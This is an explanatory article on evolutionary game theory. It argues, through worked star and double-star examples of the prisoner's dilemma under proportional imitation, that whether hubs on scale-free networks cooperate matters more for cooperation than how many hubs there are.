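# Cooperator hubs and the survival of cooperation on heterogeneous networks: why hub strategy matters more than hub count

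## What is the claim about hubs, and what game and network does it concern?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when individuals copy others who do better. One of its long-standing problems is explaining cooperation. Helping leaves the helper worse off, and those who accept help but give none do better, so a population that copies success should end up with no cooperators. Cooperation can survive, however, when each player meets only a fixed set of neighbours. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field by Szabó and Fáth, describes a 1992 model by Nowak and May in which cooperators persisted indefinitely on a square grid. Later work moved from grids, where every player has the same number of neighbours, to networks where a few players, called hubs, have far more than the rest.

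In *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) claim that whether the hubs in those networks cooperate matters more for cooperation than how many hubs there are. They were disputing a common reading of earlier simulations by Santos and Pacheco, which holds that a very uneven network promotes cooperation by itself. The networks in their paper all had the same number of hubs, but cooperation did well on some and badly on others. The finding concerns a particular game, family of networks and way of copying.

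### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs, first in general form and then in two simplified versions common in the literature.

| Your move | Partner's move | Your payoff | Weak form | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T (temptation) | T, above 1 | b |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R (reward) | 1 | b − c |
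| Defect | Defect | P (punishment) | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S (sucker's payoff) | 0 | −c |

The payoffs fall in the order T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. Defection is better in both cases, so it "strictly dominates" (*Topological traps in evolutionary games*, 2026). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

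The weak prisoner's dilemma has only one payoff to vary, T, which most studies set between 1 and 2. (Many papers call it b, but here b always means the benefit in the donation game.) A cooperator facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating in this form, because either move earns 0. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) varied both T and S in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* and found that a negative S deterred cooperation more strongly than a high T did. Much of the evidence on hubs comes from the weak form, where cooperation has to survive only a high T.

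In the donation game, a cooperator bears a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does neither. Defecting saves a player exactly c, whatever the partner does. The dilemma sharpens as c approaches b. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that in the limit cooperation becomes a pure transfer from one player to the other, with no joint gain. Exact theory mostly uses the donation game.

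### Why defectors win when everyone meets everyone

Suppose a fraction ρ of a very large population cooperates, and each player has z encounters with partners drawn at random. On average a cooperator earns z[Rρ + S(1 − ρ)] and a defector earns z[Tρ + P(1 − ρ)]. The defector's lead is

z[(T − R)ρ + (P − S)(1 − ρ)].

Both bracketed terms are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the mix of the two types. In the weak form with T = 1.5, if each player has four encounters and half the population cooperates, cooperators average 2 and defectors 3. Players copy the better earners, so ρ falls and both types earn less. When only a tenth still cooperate, cooperators average 0.4 and defectors 0.6. Defectors still earn more, so the decline continues until no cooperators remain and everyone earns nothing.

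The number of encounters z multiplies the lead but cannot change its sign, so having few partners does not by itself protect cooperators if the partners are new each time. Where cooperators are protected, it is because the same players keep meeting. Santos and colleagues checked the baseline by simulating 10,000 players, all linked to one another, and cooperators fared as badly as the formula implies.

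### The network

A network consists of nodes, here the players, and links, which join the pairs who play each other. In these models the links stay fixed, so nobody can drop a partner who defects. The degree of a node is its number of neighbours, and the degree sequence is the list of all the nodes' degrees. Two networks can have the same degree sequence but different structures. For example, six players in a ring each have degree 2, and so do six players in two separate triangles.

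In a heterogeneous network, nodes differ widely in degree. Hubs are the nodes with degrees far above average, and leaves are nodes with only one or very few neighbours, including a hub. The cut-off for hubs is a matter of convention. Nath and colleagues count every node more than one standard deviation above the mean degree, while the survey *Characterization of complex networks* counts only nodes that hold a significant fraction of all the links. Under either definition, with a fixed cut-off, the number of hubs depends only on the nodes' degrees. An experimenter can therefore test the claim by rewiring the links without changing any node's degree and observing whether cooperation changes.

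Most of the simulations use scale-free networks, in which the share of nodes with degree k falls as k^−γ, with γ typically between 2 and 3. At γ = 3, nodes with twice the degree are one-eighth as common. This decline is much slower than the exponential one in a randomly wired network, where very large degrees almost never occur.

The standard recipe for a scale-free network comes from Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*:

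1. Start with a small number of nodes.
2. Add one new node and link it to m different nodes already present.
3. Choose those m nodes at random, but in proportion to their degree: node i receives a link with probability k_i divided by the sum of all degrees.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is large enough.

If the network starts as a triangle of nodes A, B and C, with m = 2, each node has degree 2, so the first newcomer, D, is equally likely to choose any of them. If D links to A and B, those two have degree 3, C and D have degree 2, and the degrees sum to 10. The next newcomer's first link then goes to A with probability 3/10 and to C with probability 2/10, so A's extra link already makes it more likely to gain another. Barabási and Albert calculated that a node added at step s has, by step t, a degree of about m√(t/s). With m = 2 and 10,000 steps, the node from step 10 ends up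 with about 63 neighbours and the node from step 5,000 with about 3. The average degree settles near 4, the value in the simulations of both Santos and colleagues and Nath and colleagues, while roughly one node in a hundred has 20 neighbours or more.

Newcomers don't need to know every node's degree to favour well-connected nodes. Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, shows that a newcomer who lands on a random node and then links to one of its neighbours favours them anyway, because well-connected nodes are neighbours of many others.

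In networks grown this way, the oldest nodes have the most links, and many of those links run to one another. These networks therefore differ in structure from random networks with the same power-law degrees, a general point made in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024). Santos and colleagues found that this difference matters for cooperation. Because "scale-free" describes only the degrees, a result obtained on Barabási–Albert networks need not hold on every scale-free network.

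### How players copy, and why hubs earn so much

Every player is either a cooperator or a defector towards all its neighbours at once. In each round it plays one game with each of them and adds up the payoffs. This sum is its accumulated payoff. Then each player i picks one neighbour j at random and compares totals. If j earned no more, i keeps its strategy. If j earned more, i copies j's strategy with probability

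(payoff of j − payoff of i) / [(T − S) × the larger of their two degrees].

All players update simultaneously, and then the next round begins. Szabó and Fáth trace this copying rule to the economist Karl Schlag and call it proportional imitation because the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff gap. The denominator keeps the probability between 0 and 1 because, with P = 0 and S no higher than 0 as in these simulations, the gap between two neighbours cannot exceed it.

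For example, in the weak form with T = 1.5, a defector i with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 × 1.5 = 3. One of those neighbours, j, is a hub with 20 neighbours, 12 of them cooperators. The hub earns 1 from each of the 12 and nothing from the other 8, so its total is 12. If i compares itself with the hub, it copies cooperation with probability (12 − 3) / (1.5 × 20) = 0.3. If the hub compares itself with i, it keeps cooperating.

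The defector earned much more per game, 1.5 against the hub's 0.6, so it would have come out ahead if each total had been divided by the player's degree. The hub had the higher total because it played more games. Santos and colleagues make the general point that if a cooperator and a defector have equally many neighbours, and equally many defectors among them, the defector must earn more. With four neighbours each, two of them defectors, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3 at T = 1.5. If the cooperator has ten neighbours instead, still with two defectors, it earns 8 against the defector's 3. On a heterogeneous network, the order of T, R, P and S therefore no longer determines which player looks successful.

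If all their neighbours cooperate, a cooperator with 60 links earns 60, while one with two links earns 2. This assumes that every link adds another full-value game and costs nothing to maintain. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023) cites earlier work reporting that charging players to take part weakens the advantage of heterogeneous networks.

High earnings do not favour cooperation by themselves, though. If the hub in the example had defected, it would have earned 18 instead of 12 from the same 12 cooperating neighbours, and its poorer neighbours would have copied defection. A hub's influence comes from its position and is, at least at first, the same whether it cooperates or defects, so the number of hubs does not determine the outcome.

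Hubs' support for cooperation depends on players copying their neighbours. With the same figures, a hub that could work out its best reply to those neighbours would defect and take the 18. Every other player would also defect, and cooperation would disappear. Szabó and Fáth therefore doubt that hubs would support cooperation among players who choose best replies. Smaller changes to the copying rule also matter. In a group version of the dilemma, *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) finds that hubs seldom imitate low-degree neighbours when only payoffs count, but that their advantage becomes fragile when players also tend to conform.

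### What it means for cooperation to survive

Researchers use at least three tests of whether a network sustains cooperation, and a network can pass one and fail another.

The simplest test is to start with all cooperators, switch one player to defection, and see whether defection spreads. It resembles evolutionary stability, the classical requirement that a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot invade. The choice of player does not matter in a well-mixed population, but it matters a great deal on a heterogeneous network, where the defector may appear on a leaf or on the largest hub. A statement that a network "resists defection" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the defector starts.

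Large simulations usually measure the long-run share of cooperators instead. Santos and colleagues, and later Nath and colleagues, assign each strategy to a random half of the players, run 10,000 rounds, and average the share of cooperators over the next 1,000. They repeat this over many runs and networks. This start is harder for cooperators than a single defector, because about half the hubs defect from the outset. An average of 0.6 could mean that cooperators and defectors coexist in every run, or that cooperators took over completely in six runs out of ten and vanished in the other four.

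Theorists seeking exact results prefer to measure fixation, the takeover of the whole population by one strategy. Copying cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so without mutation a finite population must eventually become all cooperators or all defectors, though on a large network this can take far longer than any simulation runs. Theorists therefore place a single cooperator among defectors and calculate the probability that its strategy takes over. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) gives the usual benchmark of 1/N, which is the probability in a population of N if payoffs have no influence. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) also defines the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. Such calculations mostly assume weak selection, meaning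 that payoffs only slightly change the chance of being copied. A network can count as favouring cooperation even if cooperators rarely take over. Among 1,000 players the benchmark is 0.1 per cent, so a network that doubles the probability to 0.2 per cent favours cooperation by this measure, although the lone cooperator's strategy still dies out 998 times in 1,000.

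## Why does the hub's strategy decide the outcome on a star network?

A star is the simplest network with a hub. The hub is linked to every other player, and those players, the leaves, are not linked to each other. Nath and colleagues use a star with one hub and five leaves to explain what they saw in their large simulations, because it is small enough to work out every possible course of play by hand. They set R = 1, T = 1.01 and P = S = 0, so defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff only one per cent higher than cooperating with it. Players add up their payoffs and all update at once by proportional imitation.

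A leaf plays only one game per round, so it can earn at most 1.01. Its only neighbour is the hub, so it compares itself with the hub every round and can switch only to the hub's strategy. The hub picks any particular leaf for comparison only one time in five. The star can end up with the strategy the hub did not start with only if the hub switches, and the hub will switch only if a leaf playing the other strategy earns more than the hub.

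### A defecting hub

If the hub defects and all five leaves cooperate, the hub earns 5 × 1.01 = 5.05 and each leaf earns 0. The denominator in the copying rule is also 1.01 × 5 = 5.05, so each leaf copies the hub with probability 5.05/5.05 = 1, and everyone defects in the next round. The six players together earn 10 per round under full cooperation, 5.05 in the round when only the hub defects, and nothing after that.

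The leaves of a defecting hub surrounded by cooperators always copy it, whatever the hub's size or the value of T. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2009) shows that such a hub earns T times its degree, which is exactly the denominator of the copying probability, so that probability is 1.

A defecting hub always leads to full defection, however many leaves cooperate at the start, but the process is slower if only some do. With m cooperating leaves, the hub earns 1.01m, and each of those leaves copies the hub with probability m/5 per round. The last cooperating leaf therefore switches with probability 0.2 per round, which takes five rounds on average. The hub never switches, because a cooperating leaf earns nothing from it.

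### A cooperating hub

When the hub and four leaves cooperate and one leaf defects, the hub earns 4, the defector 1.01 and each cooperating leaf 1. The defector copies the hub with probability (4 − 1.01)/5.05 = 2.99/5.05, or about 0.59, and goes back to cooperating after 1.7 rounds on average. Defection cannot spread in the meantime because the hub earns more than the defector and will not copy it, and the other leaves have no link to the defector.

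Nath and colleagues conclude that a star withstands invasion by defectors as long as its hub cooperates. This holds for one, two or three defecting leaves but not for four or five. A cooperating hub earns 1 from each cooperating leaf and nothing from the rest, while each defecting leaf earns 1.01 from the hub. The hub is therefore safe with two cooperating leaves, when it earns 2, but not with one, when it earns only 1.

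In that case the hub usually takes a long time to defect. In each round it picks one of the four defecting leaves with probability 0.8 and then copies it with probability 0.01/5.05, so its chance of defecting is about 0.0016. It cooperates for about 630 rounds on average, and in about 85 per cent of runs it is still cooperating after 100 rounds. But the defecting leaves earn more than the hub and never copy it, so its position cannot improve and it eventually defects. A cooperating hub with no cooperating leaves earns 0 while each defecting leaf earns 1.01, and it lasts only five rounds on average.

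| Hub | Cooperating leaves | Hub earns | What can change, with its chance per round | Final state | Average rounds to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 5 | 5.05 | each cooperating leaf defects: 1 | full defection | 1 |
| Defects | 4 | 4.04 | each cooperating leaf defects: 0.8 | full defection | 4.0 |
| Defects | 3 | 3.03 | each cooperating leaf defects: 0.6 | full defection | 5.0 |
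| Defects | 2 | 2.02 | each cooperating leaf defects: 0.4 | full defection | 5.3 |
| Defects | 1 | 1.01 | the cooperating leaf defects: 0.2 | full defection | 5 |
| Defects | 0 | 0 | nothing | full defection | 0 |
| Cooperates | 5 | 5 | nothing | full cooperation | 0 |
| Cooperates | 4 | 4 | the defecting leaf cooperates: 0.59 | full cooperation | 1.7 |
| Cooperates | 3 | 3 | each defecting leaf cooperates: 0.39 | full cooperation | 2.9 |
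| Cooperates | 2 | 2 | each defecting leaf cooperates: 0.20 | full cooperation | 4.7 |
| Cooperates | 1 | 1 | the hub defects: 0.0016 | full defection | about 636 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 0 | the hub defects: 0.2 | full defection | 5 |

The starting position determines the final state in all twelve cases, and chance affects only how long the star takes to reach it. In ten of the cases, the star settles on the hub's initial strategy.

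### How much depends on the payoffs and the copying rule

Setting T as low as 1.01 matters little on the star, because any T between 1 and 2 produces the same winners. A cooperating hub is safe if it has more than T cooperating leaves, so two are enough throughout this range. Raising T to 1.5 changes only the speeds. A single defecting leaf then reverts with probability 0.33 instead of 0.59, and a hub with one cooperating leaf lasts about 19 rounds instead of 630. A new outcome appears only when T is exactly 2. A hub with two cooperating leaves then earns 2, as does each of the three defecting leaves, and the mixture stops changing because nobody copies a neighbor with equal earnings.

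Adding leaves does not raise the number of cooperators the hub needs either. A cooperating hub with 50 leaves also needs only two cooperators among them, because defecting leaves do not lower its payoff when S = 0.

The same strategies also win under the simpler copying rule in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*. Each player compares itself with all its neighbours, rather than one chosen at random, and always copies the strategy of the one with the highest payoff if that payoff is strictly greater than its own. On the star, this rule leads to the same final state as proportional imitation in all twelve cases and never takes more than two rounds. The hub with one cooperating leaf, which lasts for hundreds of rounds under proportional imitation, switches immediately.

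The result requires that players never copy a neighbour with a lower payoff. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that allows this, under which a player due to update always copies some neighbour and is more likely to copy one with a higher payoff. A cooperating hub can then copy defection from a single leaf, even if the hub's payoff is far higher, and it has more chances to do so the more often it updates. The outcomes in the table are therefore no longer certain for the star, and exact theory for weak selection, where such copying is common, leads to different conclusions about hubs.

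### Where the invader lands

On a six-player star where everyone cooperates, one randomly chosen player switches to defection. The hub converts a defecting leaf back to cooperation, but if the hub itself defects, cooperation disappears after one round. Defection therefore takes over with probability 1/6, the chance that the chosen player is the hub.

Raghunandan and Subramanian (2012), in *Sustaining Cooperation on Networks*, prove that on any network, any number of defectors can be placed so that none of them reverts to cooperation. Their model has the same weak payoffs and also adds them up, and a defector reverts if some cooperating neighbour earns more than it does. For the proof, they take the placement that gives the cooperators the smallest total income. If a defector had a richer cooperating neighbour, swapping the two would make that total smaller still, which is a contradiction.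 On the five-leaf star with one defector, this placement puts the defector on the hub, which leaves the cooperators with nothing. A defector on a leaf would leave them with 8, made up of 4 for the hub and 1 for each of the other four leaves.

For this reason, Raghunandan and Subramanian place defectors at random instead, and ask whether almost all of them revert with probability approaching 1 as the network grows. A star network fails this test however large it is. If a tenth of the players defect, there is a one-in-ten chance that the hub is among them, and in that case no defector reverts. Adding leaves does not reduce that risk, because there is still only one hub.

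A lone cooperator among defectors does much worse than a lone defector among cooperators. On a leaf, it earns nothing and eventually copies the hub. On the hub, it also earns nothing, while each leaf collects 1.01 from it. Its fixation probability is therefore 0, whereas a lone defector's is 1/6, equal to the 1/N benchmark. The star supports cooperation well by the invasion test, since it repels a single defector five times out of six, but poorly by the fixation test. Occupying the hub gives a cooperator an advantage only if at least two leaves also cooperate.

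Large simulations start from a mixture of cooperators and defectors, which gives cooperation a better chance on the star. If each of the six players cooperates or defects on a coin toss, the hub cooperates half the time. The five leaves have 32 equally likely patterns. One has no cooperators and five have exactly one, so 26 have two or more. Cooperation wins when the hub and at least two leaves cooperate, which has probability 0.5 × 26/32, or about 41 per cent.

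Larger stars rarely have too few cooperating leaves. With ten leaves, cooperation already wins in more than 49 per cent of cases, so the hub's randomly assigned starting strategy decides nearly every outcome. If exactly half the nodes start as cooperators, as in the large simulations, the small star has three cooperators. When the hub is one of them, it has exactly the two cooperating leaves it needs, so cooperation always wins. This happens in 50 per cent of cases.

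All of these cases have one hub, so the number of hubs cannot explain why their outcomes differ. The number of cooperators is also a poor predictor, since five cooperators lose if the only defector is the hub, while three win if one of them is the hub.

### Opposite feedbacks

Cooperating and defecting hubs start with the same influence, but their incomes then move in opposite directions. A cooperating hub with two cooperating leaves earns 2, and each defecting leaf copies it with probability 0.20. When a third leaf cooperates, the hub earns 3 and the probability rises to 0.39, and with a fourth it rises to 0.59. Each leaf that switches to cooperation makes the next switch more likely, and the hub ends up earning 5.

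A defecting hub gets its payoff from cooperating leaves. Each leaf that copies the hub stops contributing, so as defection spreads, the hub's payoff falls from 5.05 towards 0 and the remaining cooperators come under less pressure to defect. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, explain that on networks with hubs in general, successful defectors surround themselves with defectors and earn less over time, while successful cooperators earn more. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, give the same account for group dilemmas on scale-free networks, where hubs of both types spread their strategies easily at first because they earn a lot and many neighbours compare themselves with them.

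On an isolated star, cooperation never wins against a defecting hub, even though the hub's income falls as its leaves copy it. By the time that income reaches 0, every leaf has become a defector and earns 0 as well. Imitation can only spread a strategy that somebody still plays, and no cooperator is left for the hub to copy. The negative feedback only slows the conversion of the last few leaves.

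A defecting hub's weakness matters only if the hub has a neighbour outside its own star whose payoff does not depend on it. A second, cooperating hub with its own leaves could be such a neighbour, though in Nath and colleagues' two-hub networks, defection can also spread between the hubs.

### What changes when cooperating with a defector is costly

So far a cooperating hub has lost nothing by interacting with defectors, but when S is below 0 it loses payoff to each one. Santos and colleagues write the total payoff for a cooperator with N neighbours, N_D of them defectors, as N + (S − 1)N_D. For the hub of the small star with m cooperating leaves, this is m + S(5 − m). The hub is safe only if that total exceeds the 1.01 earned by a defecting leaf.

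At S = −0.5, two cooperating leaves are no longer enough, because the hub gets 2 from them and loses 1.5 to the other three. It ends up with 0.5 and eventually copies a defector. At S = −1, even three are too few, by the same margin of 0.01 as before.

| S | Cooperating leaves the hub needs, out of 5 | Chance that cooperation wins from coin tosses | Cooperating leaves a hub with 50 leaves needs |
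|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 41% | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 25% | 18 |
| −1 | 4 | 9% | 26 |

When the small star starts from an exact half-and-half split, setting S to −0.5 is enough to cut cooperation from 50 per cent to zero, because a cooperating hub then needs three cooperating leaves and has only two. A defecting hub never receives S, so it still takes the whole star to full defection.

The last column shows why a negative S threatens cooperation differently from a high T. Raising T slightly increases each defecting leaf's payoff, which makes little difference to a hub with many links. A negative S lowers the hub's payoff once for every defecting neighbour, so the number of cooperating leaves a hub needs grows with its number of links. A large hub needs about a third of its leaves to cooperate at S = −0.5, and about half at S = −1. This fits the finding of Santos and colleagues that a negative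 S deterred cooperation more than temptation did. If each leaf had an even chance of starting as a cooperator, a hub with 50 leaves would usually meet the first requirement but would meet the second only about 44 per cent of the time.

The damage depends on the hub contributing the full amount in every game. Pacheco and colleagues compare this with a rule under which each cooperator has a fixed amount to give and divides it equally among its games. In their game, two partners may each contribute to a pot, which grows by a factor F between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. Take F = 1.5 and a contribution of 1. A cooperator facing a defector gets back 0.75, a loss of 0.25. If the hub of the five-leaf star contributes 1 to each of its games, it needs three cooperating leaves to out-earn a defecting leaf. If it contributes 0.2 to each game instead, it needs only one, because it then nets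 0.5 in total while a defecting leaf gets 0.15 from it. Pacheco and colleagues found that dividing the contribution greatly increased cooperation on scale-free networks. It makes it much easier for a cooperating hub to get started, but a star whose hub defects still ends in full defection.

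## What happens when a defecting hub is linked to a cooperating hub?

A defecting hub at the centre of a single star never returns to cooperation, because it soon has no cooperator left to copy. If it is linked to a cooperating hub, it can copy that hub and return to cooperation. But the cooperating hub can also copy the defector, and researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely.

Santos and Pacheco argued in 2005 that a defector who takes over a hub will almost surely lose it to a neighbouring cooperating hub, because a defecting hub's payoff falls as its neighbours copy it. Szabó and Fáth give the same explanation in their review and conclude that connected hubs cause the high cooperation seen on scale-free networks. Nath and colleagues instead see the link between hubs as a weak point, through which a defecting hub "can easily affect its neighboring cooperator hub". Both sides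 assume the weak prisoner's dilemma, accumulated payoffs and copying of better-paid neighbours, so their arguments can be compared on small networks by following the play past the first round.

### Ten players, two hubs

Nath and colleagues give an example with ten players and 13 links, with T = 1.01 and S = 0 as on their star. Two of the players are linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting. Nath and colleagues calculate that the cooperating hub copies the defecting one with probability 0.207, and infer that "defection is likely to dominate the population".

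The reported copying probability of 0.2079 follows if each hub has five neighbours and everyone except the defecting hub cooperates. The defecting hub then earns 5 × 1.01 = 5.05. The cooperating hub earns 1 from each of its four cooperating neighbours and nothing from the defector, for a total of 4. The probability is therefore (5.05 − 4)/5.05, but it applies only after the cooperating hub has picked the defecting hub for comparison. The cooperating hub picks each of its five neighbours equally often, so its chance of copying the defector in the first round is about 0.04.

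The hubs' own payoffs are enough to calculate that risk, but what happens next depends on how the other eight players are linked. More than one arrangement fits ten players, 13 links and two linked hubs of degree 5. In the simplest, each hub has four neighbours of its own, who are linked to each other in two pairs.

Each of the defecting hub's own neighbours copies it with probability 0.40 in the first round, and those that do stop adding to its payoff. The cooperating hub still earns 4 because its own neighbours have no contact with any defector.

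| Defecting hub's own neighbours still cooperating | Defecting hub earns | Cooperating hub earns | Chance per round that the cooperating hub defects | Chance per round that the defecting hub cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.05 | 4 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.04 | 4 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.03 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.01 | 4 | 0 | 0.12 |

The comparison reverses once two of the four neighbours have defected, which happens in the first round more than half the time. The cooperating hub has only about a 5 per cent chance of ever defecting. If it is still cooperating after the first few rounds, it keeps cooperating, and the defecting hub eventually copies it.

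Cooperation doesn't recover completely, though. In most runs, all four of the defecting hub's neighbours have defected by the time it switches to cooperation. The hub then earns 1 from the other hub and nothing from these neighbours, while each neighbour earns 1.01 from it, so none of them switches back. The usual result is six cooperators and four defectors, so defection doesn't dominate.

A different arrangement leads to the outcome Nath and colleagues describe. Suppose the two linked hubs share the same four neighbours, and each neighbour is linked to one further player. This network also has ten players and 13 links, and the first-round calculation again gives 0.2079. But now each neighbour who copies the defecting hub reduces both hubs' earnings. If c of the shared neighbours still cooperate, the cooperating hub earns c and the defecting hub earns 1.01(c + 1), which is always more. The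 cooperating hub therefore has at least a 0.04 chance of switching to defection in every round and lasts at most 25 rounds on average. It never brings the other hub back to cooperation, and the network always ends in full defection.

A one-step probability of 0.207 is therefore compatible with either a 5 per cent or a 100 per cent chance of full defection, depending on whether the cooperating hub has cooperating neighbours whom the defecting hub can't reach directly.

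### Cutting the link

Nath and colleagues compare this network with a second one of the same size, in which the cooperating hub never switches. In one sentence they describe the second network's two hubs as "directly connected", but this is probably a mistake. They attribute the first network's vulnerability to the direct link between its hubs, and the second network has a lower S-metric, a measure that is high when high-degree nodes are linked to each other.

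If the hubs are not linked and each still has five neighbours, they must share at least two of the eight other players. Suppose they share exactly two, so each has three neighbours of its own. Every non-hub keeps degree 2 if the six unshared players are linked in three pairs: two neighbours of the cooperating hub, two neighbours of the defecting hub, and one neighbour of each hub. The players in the first pair never meet a defector, so the cooperating hub always earns at least 2. Its defecting neighbours never earn more than 1.01, so it never switches, as Nath and colleagues report.

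The defecting hub never switches either. Each of its neighbours has only one other link, so a cooperating neighbour can earn at most 1, while the hub earns at least 1.01 from that neighbour. The three neighbours it doesn't share with the other hub end up as permanent defectors, and the two shared players keep switching between cooperating and defecting. Usually five or six of the ten players cooperate, about as many as in the linked network whose hubs had separate neighbours. Cutting the link between the hubs removed a 5 per cent risk of losing all cooperation, but also the only way the cooperating hub could convert the defecting one.

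### Two stars joined at their hubs

Changes in strategy are easier to calculate on a double star because its leaves aren't linked to each other. In this example, two linked hubs have five leaves each, so each hub has degree 6. Everyone cooperates except one hub, and T is again 1.01.

In the first round, the defecting hub earns 6.06 and the cooperating hub earns 5. The cooperating hub picks the defecting hub one time in six and then copies it with probability 1.06/6.06, so its risk of switching is about 0.03. In the same round, all five of the defecting hub's leaves copy it with certainty, which cuts its income to the 1.01 it gets from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub now earns less than the cooperating hub, so the cooperating hub is no longer at risk of copying it. From then on, whenever the defecting hub picks the cooperating hub, it copies it with probability (5 − 1.01)/6.06. This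 gives it a chance of about 0.11 per round of switching to cooperation, so the switch takes nine rounds on average.

Li and colleagues work through the same sequence with general formulas and conclude that the converted hub's neighbours then copy it, so that cooperation spreads to the whole double star. Under the copying rule as stated, however, its five defecting leaves never copy it, because each earns 1.01 while the hub earns only 1, from the other hub. About once in 700 rounds the hub copies one of these leaves and defects again, then returns to cooperation after about nine rounds, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Seven of the twelve players cooperate almost all the time, while these five leaves always defect.

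With one more cooperating neighbour, the converted hub would earn 2, and each defecting leaf would copy it with probability 0.16 per round, which would be enough to bring the leaves back to cooperation. The simulation by Li and colleagues has a source of such neighbours, because leaves adopt one another's strategies with probability 0.1 even though they are not linked. With hubs of degree 50 and T = 1.5, the researchers found that cooperation on the defecting hub's star fell almost to zero, but the cooperating hub then converted the defecting one, and cooperation recovered across the whole star.

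The temptation payoff, T, matters a good deal on the double star, although it had little effect on which strategy wins on a single star. This is because a hub that has switched to cooperation depends on a single cooperating neighbour, while every defecting leaf earns T from it.

| T | Risk to the cooperating hub in the first round | Chance per round that the defecting hub then cooperates | Share of later rounds in which the second hub cooperates |
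|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 99% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 38% |

The last column assumes that the first hub survived the opening round, after which it is safe at all three values of T. Its five leaves also keep cooperating. A negative S has a similar effect on the second hub. With S = −0.5 and T = 1.01, a newly converted hub earns 1 from the other hub and loses 2.5 to its leaves. It quickly gives up cooperation and cooperates only about 22 per cent of the time.

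Neither strategy takes over in these runs, however long they last. Under proportional imitation, players copy only neighbours who earn more than they do, so a finite population is not certain to settle on one strategy. Meng and colleagues use a rule that sometimes lets players copy neighbours who earn no more than they do. They describe cooperation taking over a double star in four stages, gaining one hub, then that hub's neighbours, then the other hub and finally the remaining leaves. Either hub can still return to defection before the last stage, though this happens less often if hubs rarely update.

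### Updating one player at a time

In the calculations so far, all players update together, so the defecting hub's five leaves all defect at once and none are cooperating when the hub switches to cooperation. If players update one at a time in random order, the leaves defect one by one. After two leaves have defected, the defecting hub earns 4.04 and the cooperating hub earns 5, so the defecting hub can switch while up to three of its leaves still cooperate. If it does, it earns at least 2, and the leaves that defected return to cooperation.

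For the double star with T = 1.01, this changes the outcomes as follows:

| | All players update together | One player updates at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Full defection | 3% | 0.6% |
| Full cooperation | 0% | 25% |
| Permanent mixture, with five defecting leaves | 97% | 75% |

When players update one at a time, the cooperating hub is at less risk because any of five leaves may update before it, and the first leaf to defect removes nearly all of the defecting hub's lead. Szabó and Fáth cite simulations in which one-at-a-time updating made no qualitative difference. That fits what happens to the hubs here, since the cooperating hub nearly always keeps its strategy under both schedules. Whether the other hub's leaves recover depends much more on the order of updates.

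### Larger hubs and mixed starts

With hubs of degree 50 and T = 1.5, the defecting hub earns 75 in the first round and the cooperating hub earns 49. If the cooperating hub picks the defecting hub for comparison, it copies it with probability 0.35. But it has 50 neighbours and picks the defecting hub only one time in fifty, so its chance of switching in that round is about 0.007. The defecting hub picks the cooperating hub just as rarely and needs about 80 rounds to switch. The payoff gap lasts long enough for this to happen, because the cooperating hub keeps earning 49 while the defecting hub's income falls to 1.5 and stays there.

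The two hubs can differ in size. Suppose the defecting hub has 100 neighbours and the cooperating hub has six, five of which are cooperating leaves. At T = 1.01, the defecting hub earns 101 in the first round, but the cooperating hub's risk of copying it is only 0.16 because it must first pick the defector out of six neighbours. If the smaller hub keeps cooperating, it earns 5 to the larger hub's 1.01, although the larger hub will take about 2,500 rounds to copy it.

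All these starting conditions favour the cooperating hub by surrounding it with cooperators. Szabó and Fáth describe a harder test, in which two linked hubs each have 49 other neighbours, half of whom defect at first. At T = 1.5, the defecting hub starts with an income of about 38 and the cooperating hub with about 25. Averaged over 1,000 runs, cooperation rose around the cooperating hub and fell around the defecting one until the cooperating hub earned the most and the other players followed it. Like Li and colleagues, they let the outer players copy one another at random with probability 0.1, to stand in for the rest of a large network. They say this result holds only if the hubs have many neighbours and this outside influence is not too strong. A slight difference in the hubs' sizes does not change the result.

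Unlike a hub in an isolated pair, a defecting hub on a large scale-free network may have many cooperating hubs as neighbours, and it keeps earning from them after its leaves have defected. Suppose it has five leaves and is linked to ten cooperating hubs, each with five cooperating leaves. After its own leaves defect, it still earns 10.10 at T = 1.01. Each cooperating hub earns 5 and defects with probability 0.06 per round, so several of them are likely to switch before the defecting hub's income falls below theirs. But if the ten cooperating hubs are also linked to each other, each earns 14, more than the defecting hub, so none of them will copy it.

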